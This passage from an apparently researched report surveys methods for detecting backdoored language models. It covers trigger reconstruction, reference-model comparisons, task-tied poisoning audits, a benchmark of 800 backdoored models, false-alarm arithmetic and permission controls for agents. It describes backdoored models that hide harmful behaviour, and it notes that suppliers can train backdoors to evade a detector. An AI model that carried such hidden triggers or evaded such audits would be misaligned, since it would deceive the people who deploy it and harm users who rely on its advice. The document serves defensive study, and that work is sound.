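Running the models worked better than reading the weights. Bulut gave the original and the suspect the same six example tasks, listed the tokens that the suspect was more likely to write than the original, and passed this list to the same reviewer. The reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoors had apparently shifted the probabilities slightly even without the trigger, but not enough to change what the models normally wrote. The comparison took only twelve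 passes through the models, so a defender who has the original has little reason to skip it.

### Reconstructing a trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft needs no reference and no further training. It works because models memorize some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The researchers gave a suspect model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The text it generated often contained whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

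The scanner then collects strings that recur in this text and tests each candidate $x$ with a set of ordinary prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attention}} + \delta\,L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta\,L_{\text{divergence}}\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights, and a low total suggests a trigger. The first term is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate's. This pattern suggests a trigger because the backdoored models processed triggers almost separately from the rest of the input. The second term mainly measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens as entropy, which is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The third is low when the model's usual answer has become unlikely. The scanner then adds the ten lowest-scoring candidates to other prompts and checks whether any sharply changes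 the answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five failures, the trigger either didn't emerge from the leaked text as a separate string or didn't reach the top ten. The scanner also detected 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of these, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

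All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and the same output, so the figure of 36 out of 41 measures success on only one backdoor. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a true rate as high as 25% could still produce none. The last step also made some assumptions about the hidden behaviour, since it used one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

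Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, and they did not test direct edits such as SteerEdit. A direct edit may leave no poisoned examples in the model's memory, so the scanner's first step would have nothing to find.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes other ways to reconstruct triggers, by searching a model's activations for a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a particular year, instead of by an exact string. These methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, which requires changing the suspect model before examining it.

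### Poisoning without a trigger string

Some hidden behaviour depends on the subject or task rather than on particular words. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested Microsoft's scanner on 18 models that inserted an unwanted name whenever they performed a certain kind of task, such as writing verse. The scanner flagged none of them. Fragments of the unwanted content appeared in the leaked text of all 18, but there was no trigger string to reconstruct, and the models scored no higher than clean ones. The scanner also detected only two of four models that did have a trigger string.

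*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar problem with a backdoor tied to a topic. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the topic, and that text would not have triggered the backdoor. The test covered only the leakage step, with a single setting, so the full scanner might have done somewhat better.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea instead propose an audit that compares the suspect model with its original. It first finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most. It then samples both models' answers on those tasks and flags the suspect if any word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers and none of the original's.

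The audit identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the others came from weak attacks that seldom produced the unwanted content. Among the 53 attacks that succeeded at least 60% of the time, the audit identified the task in 45. It also flagged 1 of 30 clean models. The audit needs the poisoned task to be on its list. Without that task, it classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

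This approach would suit a hidden advertisement better than a hidden persona. A malicious or flattering persona can use different words each time, so it may not repeat any phrase often enough to reach the threshold. The audit found fewer models when the attack inserted varying members of a category, such as different countries, than when it inserted one fixed sentence. A defender could replace the phrase search with the persona directions described earlier, but would still need to guess which tasks or topics bring out the persona.

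### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

ToxScreen provides the broadest evidence on how well trigger searches work. Hughes and colleagues trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours were complying with harmful requests, using a strongly negative tone, calling harmful prompts safe, and making negative statements about one person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no reference checkpoint or training data.

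Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are other strings that produced the same behaviour. A much simpler method tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on around 150 prompts each, then ranked these candidates by how often they produced the behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

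Those results show that an effective trigger often stands out when it is on the list of candidates, but Hughes and colleagues had put it on the list themselves. A defender could test each token in a vocabulary individually, though even the 24,000 candidates required about 3.6 million trials per model. There are too many possible phrases to list them all.

Jailbreaks also make it hard to recognise a trigger. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median non-trigger string already produced harmful answers to 53% of requests. In a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a sign that a string bypasses refusal in the way a planted trigger does. If $B$ is the strength of the refusal signal, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $x$ the input, they measured

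$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},$$

which shows how a small change in the input alters the refusal signal's sensitivity to the parameters. Let $\sigma_1$ be the largest singular value of $M$. For a candidate $c$, they computed

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1\text{ with the candidate}}{\sigma_1\text{ without it}}.$$

A fall from 10 to 6 gives a ratio of 0.6. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. For backdoors that changed the tone of answers, the researchers replaced the refusal signal with one for that behaviour.

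When the trigger was a concept, related concepts also set off the backdoor in up to 97% of cases, so a defender might find the general area without finding the exact subject. The backdoor against one person had no trigger string, so a token search can't find it unless the defender already suspects who the target is.

The benchmark also tests whether backdoors are localized. Pruning half the attention heads reduced the success of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and pruning half the feed-forward layers reduced it to 7%. MMLU scores stayed at about three quarters of their original level. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were harder to separate from general ability. The same kinds of pruning lowered their success from 46% to about 26%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 44%. At 90% pruning, their measured success rose to 61–81% while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Some of that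 rise may come from a judge rating broken text as negative, but the results give little support to the idea that a defender could remove a hidden persona by cutting out a small circuit.

### How much a flag is worth

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than for the abliteration audit, because backdoors are presumably rarer than removed refusals. If a share $p$ of checkpoints has a backdoor, and a detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the clean ones, then the share of flags that are correct is

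$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 has a backdoor. The detector for Lazarus edits, with $t = 0.914$ and $f = 0.097$, would flag about 97 of the 999 clean checkpoints and would probably flag the backdoored one. Only about 0.9% of its flags would be correct. The same calculation for other detectors gives:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct flags at 1 in 1,000 |
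|---|---|---|---|
| Five neuron features | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| One-page weight summary | 85.1% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. The neuron detector would have to flag fewer than one clean checkpoint in 1,000 for half of its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would require testing thousands of clean models, but the largest clean sample among these studies had only 320.

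A flag is more likely to be correct when there is already a reason to suspect the checkpoint. If one checkpoint in ten from a certain supplier had a backdoor, about half of the neuron detector's flags would be correct. A repository could also run a second detector on the checkpoints flagged by the first. If the neuron detector and GPT-6 Astra made their mistakes independently, about 41% of the checkpoints flagged by both would have a backdoor, even if only one in 1,000 of all checkpoints had one, and the pair would catch two thirds of the backdoored checkpoints. Their mistakes are probably not independent, though, because both examine the same weights and language models inspired some of the neuron detector's features.

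At these rates, a pass from the neuron detector would lower the probability that a checkpoint has a Lazarus backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500, but it wouldn't lower the probability of a kind of backdoor that the detector can't recognise.

Tanveer built a scanner that labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and labeled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". Because it flagged every model, it missed no backdoored ones but could not clear any clean ones. The "backdoored" label was always right, but the set was small and Tanveer had also used it to develop the scanner. The "suspicious" label was almost meaningless, since 17 of the 18 models that received it were clean. Tanveer presents the scanner as a way to choose models for investigation, not to approve them.

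Researchers tested most of these detectors on attacks they already knew about when they designed the detectors, and often on attacks they had made themselves. The independent test of Microsoft's scanner suggests that performance can drop when someone other than the developers runs the test, though it included only four models with trigger strings. Suppliers who know which detector a recipient uses can also train a backdoored model to pass it, as Khilar showed with the trigger-token statistic.

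Detection may also have theoretical limits. Khilar reviews proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide backdoors in certain neural networks so that no efficient method can detect them from the weights. The proofs don't cover today's language models, and they assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. One theoretical paper that Khilar cites argues that backdoors installed by training on poisoned data are different, because a defender with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from examples. If both results carried over to language models, an attacker could hide a backdoor better by editing the weights directly than by training. The edits published so far are not close to undetectable, since simple measurements of neuron lengths expose many of them.

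### Limiting the damage from a missed backdoor

A backdoored agent can do only what its permissions allow. A model that writes a command to delete files does no damage if the surrounding software can't delete them, and a model on a computer without network access can't send data. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them. They also recommend requiring approval before an agent runs generated commands, changes files or sends data out, and logging these actions so that someone can notice misbehaviour.

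Matsuoka stresses that the permission check has to be independent of the model. If the model decides whether its own command is safe, the trigger may affect that decision too. Backups need separate protection because an agent that can alter both them and the original files can destroy both. Restoring contaminated settings or memory can also bring the problem back after someone has replaced the model.

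These controls also cover attacks that no checkpoint scanner could find, because an attacker can place a dormant instruction in an agent's stored memory or add-ons after the organisation has installed a clean model. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack in which a dormant implant led to coordinated destruction across many agents, though experiments have demonstrated the separate steps.

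Restricting a model's permissions offers much less protection when the harm comes from what the model tells people. A hidden persona can give dishonest financial advice without access to files or networks, and a reader may have no reason to question it. Logging helps only if somebody checks the advice. For such uses, it is safest to run the original developer's signed release and do any fine-tuning in-house, though this doesn't protect against an insider at the developer.
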